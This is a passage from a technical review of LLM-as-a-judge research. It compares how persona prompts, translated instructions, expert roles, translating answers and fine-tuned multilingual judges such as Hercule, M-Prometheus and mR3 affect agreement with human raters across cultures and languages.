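The best results for individual judges are more mixed. The researchers report which prompt brought each of the six judges closest to American raters on American images and to Chinese raters on Chinese images. In five of these twelve cases, the best prompt had no persona.

A persona could help more when a judge must score one culture's images by another culture's standards, for example a Chinese meal as Americans would see it. The researchers measured this on a scale from −1, where the judge's score equals the Chinese raters', to +1, where it equals the Americans'. On Chinese images, the judges averaged −0.35 over all ten prompts and −0.20 with an American persona. For an image that the Chinese raters scored 5 and the Americans scored 2, these averages correspond to scores of about 4.0 and 3.8. Only Llama 4 Scout passed the midpoint, at +0.13.

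The gap remained even after the researchers picked the best combination of judge and prompt for each task:

| Images | Target scores | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| American | American raters' | 0.59 |
| Chinese | Chinese raters' | 0.68 |
| American | Chinese raters' | 0.96 |
| Chinese | American raters' | 1.26 |

Claude Opus 4.7 achieved the error of 1.26 with an American persona. This is well below the 2.16 points separating the two groups of people on Chinese images, so the persona helped somewhat, but it is still about twice the lowest error for a judge scoring images by the standards of the images' own culture. Adding detail to the persona or changing the language of the prompt made almost no difference.

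The researchers then began each prompt with five examples of how people had scored other images, one for each score from 1 to 5, so the judges saw that low scores were allowed. On Chinese images, the judges gave no more 1s and 2s than before, and the share of 5s rose by 4 to 7 percentage points. Their error against American raters grew by 0.04 to 0.09 points, while their error against Chinese raters shrank by about the same amount.

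This happened even when the example scores came from American raters. The examples also undid much of the American persona's effect, moving the judges from −0.20 back to between −0.30 and −0.37. The researchers don't identify the cause.

VOIR DIRE has only ten human raters, all aged 24 to 30 and familiar with both cultures. People who know only one of the cultures might disagree even more. The benchmark also covers only two countries and uses opinion questions about images, so personas might work differently for written answers.

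### The country where a model was made

In VOIR DIRE, the country where a judge was developed made little difference, which gives users little reason to choose a Chinese model for Chinese content. After accounting for the image and the prompt, the American judges leaned towards the Chinese raters about 0.1 points less than the Chinese judges did. Measuring agreement by correlation instead of error showed no clear difference. The image being scored mattered far more, accounting for 57% of the variation in how far the judges leaned. Three models per country are too few to show what American or Chinese models do in general.

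Haslett and colleagues also found that a model's country mattered little, but the models in their study leaned towards Americans' answers. They gave two surveys to ten American and ten Chinese models, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. One survey was about moral values, and the other had 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable. They compared the models' answers with those of several thousand Chinese and American people.

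All 20 models answered more like the Americans than like the Chinese respondents. For example, they rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. Similarity was measured on a scale where identical patterns score 1. On the World Values Survey, the models' similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese respondents. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models.

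Personas had a small effect here too. Telling a model it was a Chinese or American national raised its similarity to people of that nationality by 0.038, compared with giving it the other nationality. On the moral questionnaire, the gain was 0.014, while the gap was about 0.18.

These figures measure the models' own answers, not their grading, so they don't contradict VOIR DIRE. A model that gives American answers about divorce won't necessarily grade a picture of dumplings by American standards. Haslett and colleagues also adjusted each model's answers to remove any general tendency to give high or low ratings, while the errors in VOIR DIRE include that tendency.

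*Too Categorical to be Human* found no effect from nationality personas, again in models' own answers. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, were asked to imagine themselves in 270 everyday situations linked to 15 emotions and rate each situation on 17 scales, such as pleasantness and effort. Compared with 72 people in the United States, the models distinguished more sharply between emotions, and their ratings varied less within each emotion.

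Giving the models different nationalities barely changed this pattern. Personality descriptions, such as high neuroticism, did change it, so the models weren't ignoring personas altogether. But all the human raters lived in the United States, so the study can't show how much the pattern should change between countries. The researchers also measured the spread of the ratings rather than whether each one was right, and a persona could improve individual ratings without changing the spread.

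Advice is another case in which a persona may not bring out what a model has learned from a language. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026), eight models gave advice on 600 personal problems, either in a language such as Korean or in English as a "native Korean speaker". When the models had to choose a course of action, the persona made them more likely to recommend confronting the other person.

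For instance, one question was about a boyfriend who responds to criticism by saying he didn't mean to. In Korean, GPT-5.5 advised explaining to him that the feedback was meant to help the relationship. When it answered in English in the role of a native Korean speaker, it advised telling him to take responsibility. Won and Hu didn't ask Korean speakers which answer was closer to their own, so the result shows only that the two methods aren't interchangeable.

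### Whether personas produce stereotypes

Occhipinti and colleagues tested whether giving a judge a persona brings its scores closer to those of people who fit the persona. Each persona specified one or two of gender, age, race and level of education, but not nationality. The judges scored English texts that 971 people had already rated: tweets for intimacy, Reddit comments for offensiveness and work emails for politeness.

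Members of a group often disagree with each other, so the researchers compared the whole spread of scores instead of the average:

similarity = 1 − distance / 4

The distance is the average number of steps the judge's probabilities must move along the five-point scale to match the group's ratings. The maximum is four steps, which gives a similarity of 0.

One comment criticised politicians for telling women what to do with their bodies. These are the ratings from four women and the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B gave to each score, where 1 is not offensive at all:

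| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Similarity to the women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% | |
| Judge without a persona | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% | 0.64 |
| Judge told it is a woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0.67 |

The persona changed the judge's view from fairly offensive to harmless, but the match barely improved because the women themselves disagreed.

On average, personas made almost no difference to models trained to follow instructions, the kind people normally use as judges. But they slightly improved the match with White raters and men, and worsened it with Black raters, Asian raters and women. The losses were largest for offensive comments, where telling a judge that it was Black lowered its similarity to Black raters by 0.074, and telling it that it was a Black woman lowered its similarity to Black women by 0.087.

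To see whether the judges were relying on stereotypes, the researchers compared each persona's effect with the group's real difference from the average rater. A faithful persona would move the judge's score by about the same amount. These are some of the results for instruction-trained models, with scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Group | Group's real difference | Effect of the persona |
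|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Offensiveness | Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness | Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Politeness | Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The persona came close to matching White raters' scores. For Black raters, it exaggerated a real difference by about half. Women rated offensiveness almost exactly as the average rater did, but the judges scored comments as more offensive when told to answer as women. The persona moved politeness scores in the wrong direction for Asian raters.

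Some of the improvements had little to do with the group either. Judges without a persona scored the emails' politeness at 0.38 on average, while people gave 0.58. Personas tended to raise the scores, which reduced the error, but only 5 of the 11 moved the scores in the direction of the group's real difference. A persona can therefore lower the error by correcting a judge's general severity, without capturing anyone's point of view. The same caution applies to the persona results in VOIR DIRE.

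The losses may come from the training that teaches models to follow instructions. In versions of the same models without this training, personas improved the match for every gender, race and education group. Larger models matched people more closely overall, but personas didn't work any better in them.

Adding detail to a persona can make it less accurate. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the personal details recorded in five datasets, using five small open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Agreement with people usually peaked when the prompt included one to three details and fell when it included every recorded detail.

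Part of this peak may be luck, because eight details make 28 possible pairs but only one full description, so pairs have more chances to produce a high score. For most models, however, the full description did significantly worse than the best shorter one on toxicity, the task where personas helped most. On that task, Mistral-7B's kappa rose from 0.276 without a persona to 0.323 when the prompt gave the rater's politics and whether they were LGBTQ. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no persona.

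One of the datasets, about emotions, also records the raters' countries. On this dataset, every persona, including those that named a country, lowered the accuracy of Gemma3-12B and DeepSeek-R1-7B. But stating the rater's age raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 12.9 percentage points. Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that the value of a detail depends on the model and the task, so a persona that makes one judge more accurate may make another less accurate.

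### Disagreement within a country

Giving a judge a national persona also assumes that people in a country share a point of view. In *CuBEs*, five people from each of 12 countries read short scenarios about AI systems and decided whether the AI was behaving badly. In one scenario, a user in the Philippines blames an illness on *usog*, a folk belief. The AI rejects this explanation but agrees to help keep a record of the visit that supposedly caused the illness. The raters had to decide whether this help encouraged the belief.

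Raters in some countries barely agreed with each other. Weighted kappa, which counts close ratings as partial agreement, was 0.54 in Nigeria and 0.52 in Egypt, but only 0.15 in the United Kingdom, 0.13 in India and 0.10 in France. A judge that answers as "a typical French person" has no clear French view to match if five French raters agree only slightly more than they would by chance.

Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1 judged the same scenarios without a persona. The two that agreed most with the local majority had a weighted kappa of about 0.63. Agreement with the majority was highest in countries where people agreed with each other. The judges' verdicts varied less from country to country than people's did. Ayad and colleagues conclude that judges tend to default to a single typical view even when the setting is local.

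Some of the variation between countries may come from the scenarios themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a separate version for each country, so a French rater and a Nigerian rater never judged exactly the same text.

Researchers can't rely on another LLM judge to check whether a persona is convincing. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on persona-written answers with those of three people who were Singaporean or had lived in Singapore for at least five years. The judge agreed with them fairly well on whether an answer expressed the right values (weighted kappa 0.63), but much less on whether its tone and reasoning seemed authentic (0.32). In *JuICE*, judges found more cultural errors when given definitions and examples of them, so similar guidance might improve checks on personas.

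A safer use of personas is to treat their scores as rough estimates and correct them with ratings from real members of the group. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) takes this approach, after finding that personas often fail for the groups they are meant to represent. The method estimates a group's average rating, not any one member's opinion. It also requires more human ratings where the model is least reliable, so people from underrepresented groups may have to do more of the rating.

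## Changing the prompt's language and the judge's stated role

Some prompt changes are meant to help the judge handle a language without changing its viewpoint, as a persona would. If a judge grades answers in Swahili, its user could translate the instructions into Swahili, translate the answers into English before grading, or tell the judge that it is an expert evaluator of Swahili. Translating the answers can add mistakes or hide existing ones, a risk that translating only the instructions avoids. Assigning an expert role involves no translation, and it prompts the judge to apply skill rather than give a local person's opinion.

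### Nine prompts and four judges

Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, tested all of these changes alongside other common ways of writing a judge's prompt:

| Strategy | What the judge receives or does |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | English instructions and a rubric |
| Scored examples | Also sees a very good and a very bad answer with their scores |
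| Separate criteria | Scores each criterion and gives a reason before the overall score |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Writes out its reasoning before scoring |
| Repeated reasoning | Reasons three times, and the most common score counts |
| Expert role | Reads that it is an experienced evaluator for the task and language |
| English with a language note | Reads which language the answer is in and that it shouldn't penalise this |
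| Translated instructions | Reads the instructions and rubric in the answer's language |
| Translate, then grade | Puts the answer into English first, then grades that version |

The judges were Aya Expanse 32B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen2.5 72B, all open-weight models, which anyone can download. They graded translations, summaries, answers to questions and solutions to maths problems in 27 languages, 20 of them from sub-Saharan Africa. Some strategies didn't suit every task, so the researchers didn't use the expert role for maths, for example, or step-by-step reasoning for translation. The experiment produced 1,068,528 scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

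Most of the graded texts were reference answers written by people, as in Fu and Liu's study, so a good judge should score nearly all of them close to 5. The main exception was a set of machine translations involving African languages, which people had already rated.

### How much depends on the judge and how much on the prompt

Mehrabi and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in scores goes with the choice of judge and how much with the choice of prompt:

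share of variance = variation associated with one factor / total variation

The judge accounted for 0.087, or 8.7%, and the prompting strategy for 0.012, or 1.2%. A further 0.056, or 5.6%, came from the interaction between them, which means that a prompt's effect depends on the judge. Here is an invented example of a pure interaction:

| | English instructions | Translated instructions |
|---|---|---|
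| Judge A | 3 | 4 |
| Judge B | 4 | 3 |

Both judges average 3.5, and so do both prompts. Knowing only the judge or only the prompt therefore doesn't help predict a score, but someone who knows both can predict it exactly.

Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that the choice of judge matters about seven times as much as the choice of prompt. That ratio covers only a prompt's average effect across judges. For someone who has already picked a judge, the interaction between judge and prompt matters too. Prompt strategy and this interaction together account for 6.8% of the variance, compared with 8.7% for the judge. Within single tasks, the prompt sometimes matters more than the judge. Strategy and interaction account for 31% of the variance in question answering, compared with 25% for the judge, and 33% in maths, compared with 22%. In summaries, they account for 22%, compared with 44% for the judge.

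Gemma's low scores with the plain prompt explain part of the interaction. With that prompt, it gave correct answers to questions an average score of 2.29 and correct maths solutions an average of 2.90. With every other prompt, its scores were in the same range as the other judges'.

The judges also disagreed about which prompts produce the highest scores. The average rank correlation between two judges' orderings of the prompts was 0.46 for translations in high-resource languages. It was 0.04 for low-resource languages, so one judge's ordering there is almost useless for predicting another's.

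### Translated instructions

The clearest disagreement concerned translated instructions. The table shows how much they changed each judge's average score compared with the plain English prompt:

| Language | Aya | Gemma | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +0.22 | +1.84 | −0.91 | −0.58 |
| French | +0.20 | +1.24 | −0.68 | −0.74 |
| Persian | −1.19 | +1.25 | −0.37 | −0.78 |
| Swahili | −1.20 | +1.33 | −0.49 | −0.06 |
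| Hausa | −1.56 | +1.19 | −0.19 | +0.07 |
| Yoruba | −2.16 | +0.76 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Igbo | +0.02 | +0.48 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| Average of 19 languages | −0.32 | +0.83 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

Translating the instructions raised Gemma's average score by 0.83 points and lowered Aya's by 0.32, although the judges graded the same content under both prompts. Aya's average fell by 2.16 points in Yoruba, which is enough to reverse a verdict. A set of Yoruba answers that Aya scored at 4.5 on average with English instructions would average about 2.3 with Yoruba instructions.

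Gemma's average rose from unusually low scores with the plain prompt. Every other strategy also raised those scores, so much of the gain is probably unrelated to translation. The fall in Aya's average comes entirely from Yoruba, Hausa, Swahili and Persian. Across the other 15 languages, its average change was about zero.

Poor translations of the instructions could explain some of the falls. The researchers report native-speaker checks only for the French, Spanish, Catalan and Persian prompts, so the Yoruba instructions may have been clumsy. But even with checked prompts, Aya lost more than a point in Persian, and both Qwen models lost more than half a point in French and Spanish.

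The translated prompts also changed more than the language. In the Catalan example printed in the paper, the judge is "an expert", while in the plain English prompt it is only an evaluator. The Catalan judge is also told to give a single score, whereas the English judge is told to score each criterion first. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of language.

### Proprietary judges and agent judges

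In two tests of other judges, translating the instructions made almost no difference. Chung and Freienthal had GPT-5-mini rescore their Estonian dialogues using instructions that a native speaker had translated into Estonian. The scores differed from those with English instructions by less than 0.05.

In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, Liu, Fan and Fu (2026) tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that outputs a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text. When Jev judged whether exam answers in 22 languages were correct, its accuracy was 89.4% with English instructions and 89.2% with translated ones. In a pairwise test in eight languages, the figures were 67.4% and 67.0%. Liu, Fan and Fu recommend English instructions by default. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives the same advice for fine-tuned judges at grading time.

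The choice of judge mattered much more in the exam test. With English instructions throughout, GPT-6.1 gave an answer the same verdict in another language as in English 97.8% of the time, compared with 93.4% for Jev and 85.7% for Qwen3.8-27B. Jev's figure fell to 77.5% in Yoruba. Across low-resource languages, Jev's most common new error was to accept a wrong answer that it had rejected in English. Liu and colleagues didn't try translated instructions with GPT-6.1.

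A much larger effect appeared with an agent judge, which plans its checks and searches through files before it decides. Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Multilingual Prompt Localization for Agent-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4o check whether 20 software projects met their requirements. They wrote the requirements in Hindi or Arabic and changed only the language of the judge's instructions. The table shows the share of requirements that GPT-4o judged to be met:

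| Language of the requirements | Instructions in the same language | Instructions in English |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 42.8% | 23.2% |
| Arabic | 23.7% | 24.1% |

Mahmood and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had more Arabic than Hindi in its training and therefore depends less on Arabic instructions. The Arabic results don't fit this explanation well, because GPT-4o passed 44.7% of requirements in English across the full set of 55 projects, and a judge that handled Arabic well should have come closer to that figure. The study has no human verdicts for comparison, so the higher pass rate in Hindi could mean that the judge found more of the evidence or that it became too lenient.

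An agent judge may be more sensitive to its instructions because it uses them at every step of its search, and an early mistake affects the later steps. But the evidence comes from one older model in two languages, and nobody has run the same comparison on a newer agent judge.

Adapting a prompt to other languages can also mean removing assumptions that suit only English. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) adapted a judge that checks the work of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as sending emails. The original prompt contained only English examples, so the judge might reject a correct email in Turkish for reasons unrelated to its content. The researchers removed these examples and made the other checks more general.

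With the new prompt, the open-weight judge gpt-oss-120b agreed closely with human verdicts, at a kappa of 0.886 in Turkish and 0.971 in English and Chinese. But Caciolai and colleagues compared the old and new prompts only in English, where the change altered just one of Llama 3.3's 462 verdicts. They didn't measure whether the new prompt helps in the other languages, as it was meant to.

Small changes in wording can matter more in some languages too. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, compared three versions of a prompt. The F1 scores (out of 100) for the best and worst versions differed by 1.0 to 1.5 points in English, Spanish and Norwegian, but by 4.2 points in Urdu. The strongest judges were the least sensitive, with average differences of less than one point for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. This may be why GPT-5-mini and Jev reacted so little to translated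 instructions, although GPT-4o's result in Hindi shows that proprietary judges aren't always stable.

### Telling the judge it is an expert

The expert role had the best average agreement with people in the study by Mehrabi and colleagues. The researchers compared the judges' scores with human ratings of African-language translations, English summaries and a second set of translations. The table gives rank correlations:

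| Strategy | Aya, African translations | Gemma, African translations | Qwen 32B, African translations | Qwen 72B, African translations | Average over all three sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert role | 0.404 | 0.423 | 0.415 | 0.366 | 0.483 |
| English with a language note | 0.326 | 0.406 | 0.398 | 0.335 | 0.422 |
| Translated instructions | 0.219 | 0.455 | 0.414 | 0.356 | 0.366 |
| Translate, then grade | 0.244 | 0.331 | 0.266 | 0.250 | 0.321 |

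The average of 0.483 overstates how well the expert role worked outside English. On the African translations alone, the expert role averaged 0.40 across the four judges, against 0.37 for English instructions with a language note. The paper describes the other two sets as English only, though a caption labels the second set of translations as English to German. Either way, the paper had no human ratings of summaries, answers or maths solutions in any African language.

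For translations, the prompt described the judge as a professional translator trained in MQM, a standard scheme for marking translation errors. Human raters had used the same scheme on the second set of translations, so some of the gain could come from naming their method rather than from the role itself.

The ratings also measure translation quality, so they are not evidence that an expert role helps a judge notice cultural errors. In *JuICE*, detailed guidance helped a judge use cultural knowledge it already had but couldn't supply knowledge it lacked, and a job title contains far less information than that guidance did.

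The correlations support part of the earlier result on translated instructions. Gemma's scores correlated best with human judgments when its instructions were in the language of the translation, so those instructions may have done more than correct its low scores. Aya's scores correlated least with human judgments under the same prompt.

A simpler approach is to tell the judge not to favour any language. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* gave its four judges this instruction, but they still changed more than a tenth of their verdicts between English and Chinese, so the instruction at best reduced the problem.

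### Translating the answer before grading

Agreement with people was lowest, at 0.321, when the judge translated the answer into English before grading it. Any misreading of the Swahili carried over into the grade. The judge also had to assess whether the Swahili was fluent, which an English translation can't show.

A separate translation system might do better. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared a judge's scores for answers in their original language with its scores for their English translations. The scores were similar for high- and medium-resource languages but differed somewhat for Zulu, possibly because the translation lost information. The comparison doesn't show which scores were more accurate.

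*Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* tested six set-ups for the judge Command A on answers that another model had written to deserve particular scores from 1 to 5. The judge's scores were closest to the intended ones when it saw eight other answers for comparison and everything stayed in the original language. Translating the answer or the question into English produced less accurate scores.

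In the same study, translation was more useful for working out why Hindi answers scored lower than English ones. The researchers translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher, even after translation into Hindi. This suggests that the answers originally written in Hindi scored lower because they were worse, not because of their language.

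Translation doesn't remove an answer's cultural content, however. After the researchers translated every answer into English, an LLM judge could still match most answers to the culture associated with their original language. A judge that applies one culture's norms could therefore apply them just as easily to a translated answer.

### Why steadier scores need not be more accurate

Mehrabi and colleagues also measured how much each judge's average score varied between languages:

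coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the language averages / mean of the language averages

A lower value means steadier scores. If a judge averages 4 in one language and 5 in another, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the mean is 4.5, so the value is 0.5 divided by 4.5, or 0.11. As in other tests of consistency, a judge that gives every answer the same score gets a perfect value of 0.

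Step-by-step reasoning was the steadiest strategy, at 0.036, and most others were between 0.10 and 0.17. But the researchers didn't use it for translation, where scores varied most between languages. On summaries alone, its value was 0.021, not far below the plain prompt's 0.031, while translated instructions were much less steady, at 0.099.

An accurate judge should also give some languages lower average scores than others, because the African machine translations differed in quality. Scores under the expert role were less consistent than under several other strategies, but they agreed most closely with people's scores.

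Averages across tasks can make a prompt look fairer than it is. With translated instructions, English answers scored on average only 0.009 points higher than answers in low-resource languages. But they scored 0.67 points higher on translation tasks and 0.47 points lower in maths, where each language had only eight problems.

Heavy use of reference answers creates a similar problem. When nearly every answer deserves a 5, any prompt that raises a judge's scores brings them closer to the correct ones, even if it would raise the scores of bad answers just as much. In a smaller test on real model outputs, the average score Qwen 32B gave fell from 4.42 to 3.35 and its scores spread more widely, so the judges don't give everything a high score. That test covered only some of the prompts and tasks, and it included the study's one proprietary judge, Gemini 2.5, only for translation.

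## Smaller judges fine-tuned for other languages

Fine-tuning changes the judge itself rather than its prompt. Developers train an existing model further on examples of grading, often in the languages it will grade. Most fine-tuned judges for languages other than English have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, so a university or a small company can run one on its own computers.

Researchers who run the judge locally don't pay a provider for every verdict, and no provider can change or withdraw the model halfway through a study. When the developers publish the training data, outsiders can check which examples influenced the verdicts. Speakers of a language can also write the examples, so they help decide what counts as a good answer.

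### How fine-tuning works

A training example combines what a judge normally sees with the verdict it should give. Here is an invented example in the format of Hercule, a judge for six languages:

| Part | Language | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Hindi | Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue |
| Answer to grade | Hindi | A correct explanation full of technical terms |
| Reference answer | English | A simple, correct explanation that deserves a 5 |
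| Rubric | English | What an answer needs for each score from 1 to 5 |
| Feedback | English | The science is right, but a child wouldn't know the word "wavelength" |
| Score | | 3 |

The first four parts are the input, and the model learns to write the last two. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −Σ log P(token)

The sum covers every token of the feedback and the score. If the model assigns a probability of 0.25 to the correct score, "3", that token adds 1.39 to the loss. At a probability of 0.8, it adds 0.22. The feedback comes first so that the model writes its reasons before it gives a score.

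The loss measures only how well the model reproduces the example. If the example's score of 3 was unfair, the model learns to score unfairly in the same way. A larger LLM wrote the feedback and assigned the scores in most of the datasets below.

### Hercule and translated examples

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs*, built the Hercule judges for Bengali, German, French, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu. They trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B for each language on 100,000 examples from the Feedback Collection, an English dataset generated with GPT-4. GPT-4o translated the instructions and answers, and everything else stayed in English. Experts who checked 100 examples per language rejected fewer than 5% of the translations.

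The same paper introduced a test called Recon, with 500 instructions written by people. GPT-4o wrote answers meant to deserve particular scores from 1 to 5, and the researchers checked that each answer fitted its score. Translators then produced versions in the six languages, taking care not to correct the mistakes in the bad answers. The table gives each judge's weighted kappa with the intended scores:

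| Judge | Bengali | German | French | Hindi | Telugu | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Hercule (8B) | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Hercule had an advantage here because GPT models wrote both its training examples and the test answers to specification. Doddapaneni and colleagues therefore also asked native speakers of four languages to score 100 ordinary chatbot answers per language. Hercule's scores correlated more closely with the speakers' scores than GPT-4o's did in Bengali (0.42 against 0.37), Telugu (0.74 against 0.62) and Urdu (0.78 against 0.67), but less closely in Hindi (0.53 against 0.61). Hercule's correlation was 0.05 higher on average, and with so few answers the smaller differences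 could be due to chance.

Training in one non-English language helped in others. A version trained only on Bengali had a kappa of 0.74 in Hindi and 0.72 in Urdu, while one trained only on the English examples had 0.08 and 0.39. The version trained on Urdu did slightly better in French than the one trained on French. The translated examples, unlike the English ones, all involved grading an answer in another language against an English rubric, and training on that task may matter more than the particular language.

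English reference answers also helped, raising kappa by 0.06 to 0.09, depending on the language, compared with no reference. The researchers tried translated references only in French, where kappa was 0.73 with them and 0.75 with English references.

### M-Prometheus and examples written in each language

In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the instructions and answers for most of their new examples directly in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi, rather than translating them. The feedback was in English. Half of these 100,000 examples were for pointwise scoring and half for pairwise judging. Claude also wrote another 80,000 examples to teach the model to grade translations. The researchers then trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on all of these examples and the English data used to train an earlier judge,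 Prometheus 2.

This table compares each model before and after fine-tuning. The first two rows give accuracy in choosing the better answer, and the last gives Kendall's tau with people's rankings of translated book excerpts:

| Test | 3B before | 3B after | 7B before | 7B after | 14B before | 14B after | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Eval | 57.9% | 63.8% | 66.1% | 69.7% | 68.2% | 77.3% | 71.9% |
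| M-RewardBench | 66.7% | 68.3% | 78.0% | 77.5% | 80.8% | 79.5% | 85.8% |
| Literary translation | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

The clearest gain was in grading literary translation, where all three versions overtook GPT-4o. The largest version also beat GPT-4o on MM-Eval, which includes tasks such as spotting an answer that mixes two languages. On M-RewardBench, fine-tuning slightly weakened the two larger models, and the original Qwen models were better at judging ordinary chat. In Zhou and colleagues' mixed-language comparisons, M-Prometheus also tended to favour answers in the language of the question.

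To find out which data helped, Pombal and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the English data alone and then with one addition at a time:

| Training data | MM-Eval | M-RewardBench | Literary translation | Win rate of chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 64.6% | 78.2% | 0.28 | 61.4% |
| With examples of grading translations | 67.5% | 78.0% | 0.42 | 59.7% |
| With examples translated into 3 languages | 62.8% | 78.2% | 0.22 | 66.5% |
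| With examples written in 3 languages | 64.8% | 76.9% | 0.32 | 68.7% |
| With examples written in 5 languages | 66.2% | 77.6% | 0.34 | 66.1% |

For the last column, the judge picked the best of 30 answers from a small chatbot in French, Chinese and Hindi. Another LLM judge compared answers with those of a larger model, and the researchers converted the results into an expected win rate for the picks over the chatbot's usual answers. Examples written in each language did better than translated ones on three of the four measures. Pombal and colleagues conclude that translated data is less effective. But GPT-4 wrote the examples they translated and Claude wrote the new ones, so the new ones may have done better because Claude writes better examples.

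The choice of starting model made a larger difference on MM-Eval. After the same English training, a Mistral model scored 54.3% and Qwen2.5 scored 64.6%. EuroLLM and Aya Expanse scored lower than Qwen2.5, at 62.6% and 59.0%, although they had been trained on relatively more non-English text.

Pombal and colleagues also tested Hercule on MM-Eval, where it was right on 49% of pairs, about the same as guessing. The test was unusually hard for Hercule because it was trained only to score single answers, but the result shows that success on Recon is little guarantee of success on other benchmarks.

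### mR3 and 72 languages

*mR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) has the widest language coverage, with 100,000 training examples in 72 languages. M-Prometheus was trained on about 480,000 examples in six languages, and more than 60% of those examples were in English.

The researchers started with over 3 million public examples that already had a correct verdict, including exam questions, mathematics, safety labels and people's preferences between answers. GPT-4.1 wrote rubrics where they were missing. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then judged every example and wrote out its reasoning, which mR3 was trained to imitate.

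Two filters reduced the collection. The first kept an example only if gpt-oss-120b reached the correct verdict in all three setups: with everything in English, with translated instructions, and with both the instructions and the reasoning in the language of the answer. The second removed examples that were easy enough for a smaller model to solve five times out of five. Training worked best when the remaining examples were ordered from easiest to hardest.

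These are average accuracies over four pairwise tests, one in English, one in Indonesian and two in many languages:

| Size | Qwen3 before | mR3 after |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 80.4% | 83.0% |
| 8B | 82.4% | 84.2% |
| 14B | 83.9% | 85.0% |

The 14-billion-parameter judge beat its teacher, gpt-oss-120b, which averaged 84.1%. However, the judge's starting model, Qwen3-14B, nearly matched the teacher before fine-tuning. As in M-Prometheus, much of the judge's quality came from the starting model.

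Training on multilingual examples seemed to help. An earlier judge, R3, started from the same Qwen3-14B but trained only on English examples. Its score rose from 89.7% to 91.0% on the English test but fell slightly on the other three, whereas mR3 improved on all four. R3 had only 4,000 examples, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference.

English instructions and English reasoning still gave the best verdicts. Reasoning in the answer's language improved the most with training, and it matters to users who want to check a judge's reasons. Native speakers rated the factual correctness of this reasoning at 2.78 out of 3 for mR3 and 2.06 for the original Qwen3-14B.

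A judge with higher test scores was not always better for training a chatbot. mR3 averaged 4.2 points more than Nemotron-Multilingual-49B on the four tests. When Anugraha and colleagues trained one copy of a chatbot on each judge's verdicts, the mR3 copy did better on exams and mathematics. On open-ended requests, it beat a fixed opponent 45.2% of the time, compared with 47.0% for the Nemotron copy, although another LLM judge decided the winners.

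### English, Spanish and Basque

*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, a May 2026 study from the University of the Basque Country, shows that fine-tuning can improve a judge's results on one kind of test and worsen them on another. The researchers machine-translated the Feedback Collection into Spanish and Basque and used it to train several judges, including Latxa, a version of Llama 3.1 that already had extra training in Basque.

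They tested the judges on new translations of Recon, which resembles the training data because GPT models produced both. Their other test, FLASK, has 2,000 answers that people scored. The paper's comparison with other judges gives these correlations on Recon:

| Judge | English | Spanish | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa 8B, fine-tuned | 0.836 | 0.816 | 0.805 |
| Latxa 70B, fine-tuned | 0.831 | 0.816 | 0.828 |
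| Llama 8B, before fine-tuning | 0.678 | 0.669 | 0.388 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 0.741 | 0.757 | 0.732 |
| M-Prometheus | 0.829 | 0.784 | 0.689 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.844 | 0.818 | 0.700 |

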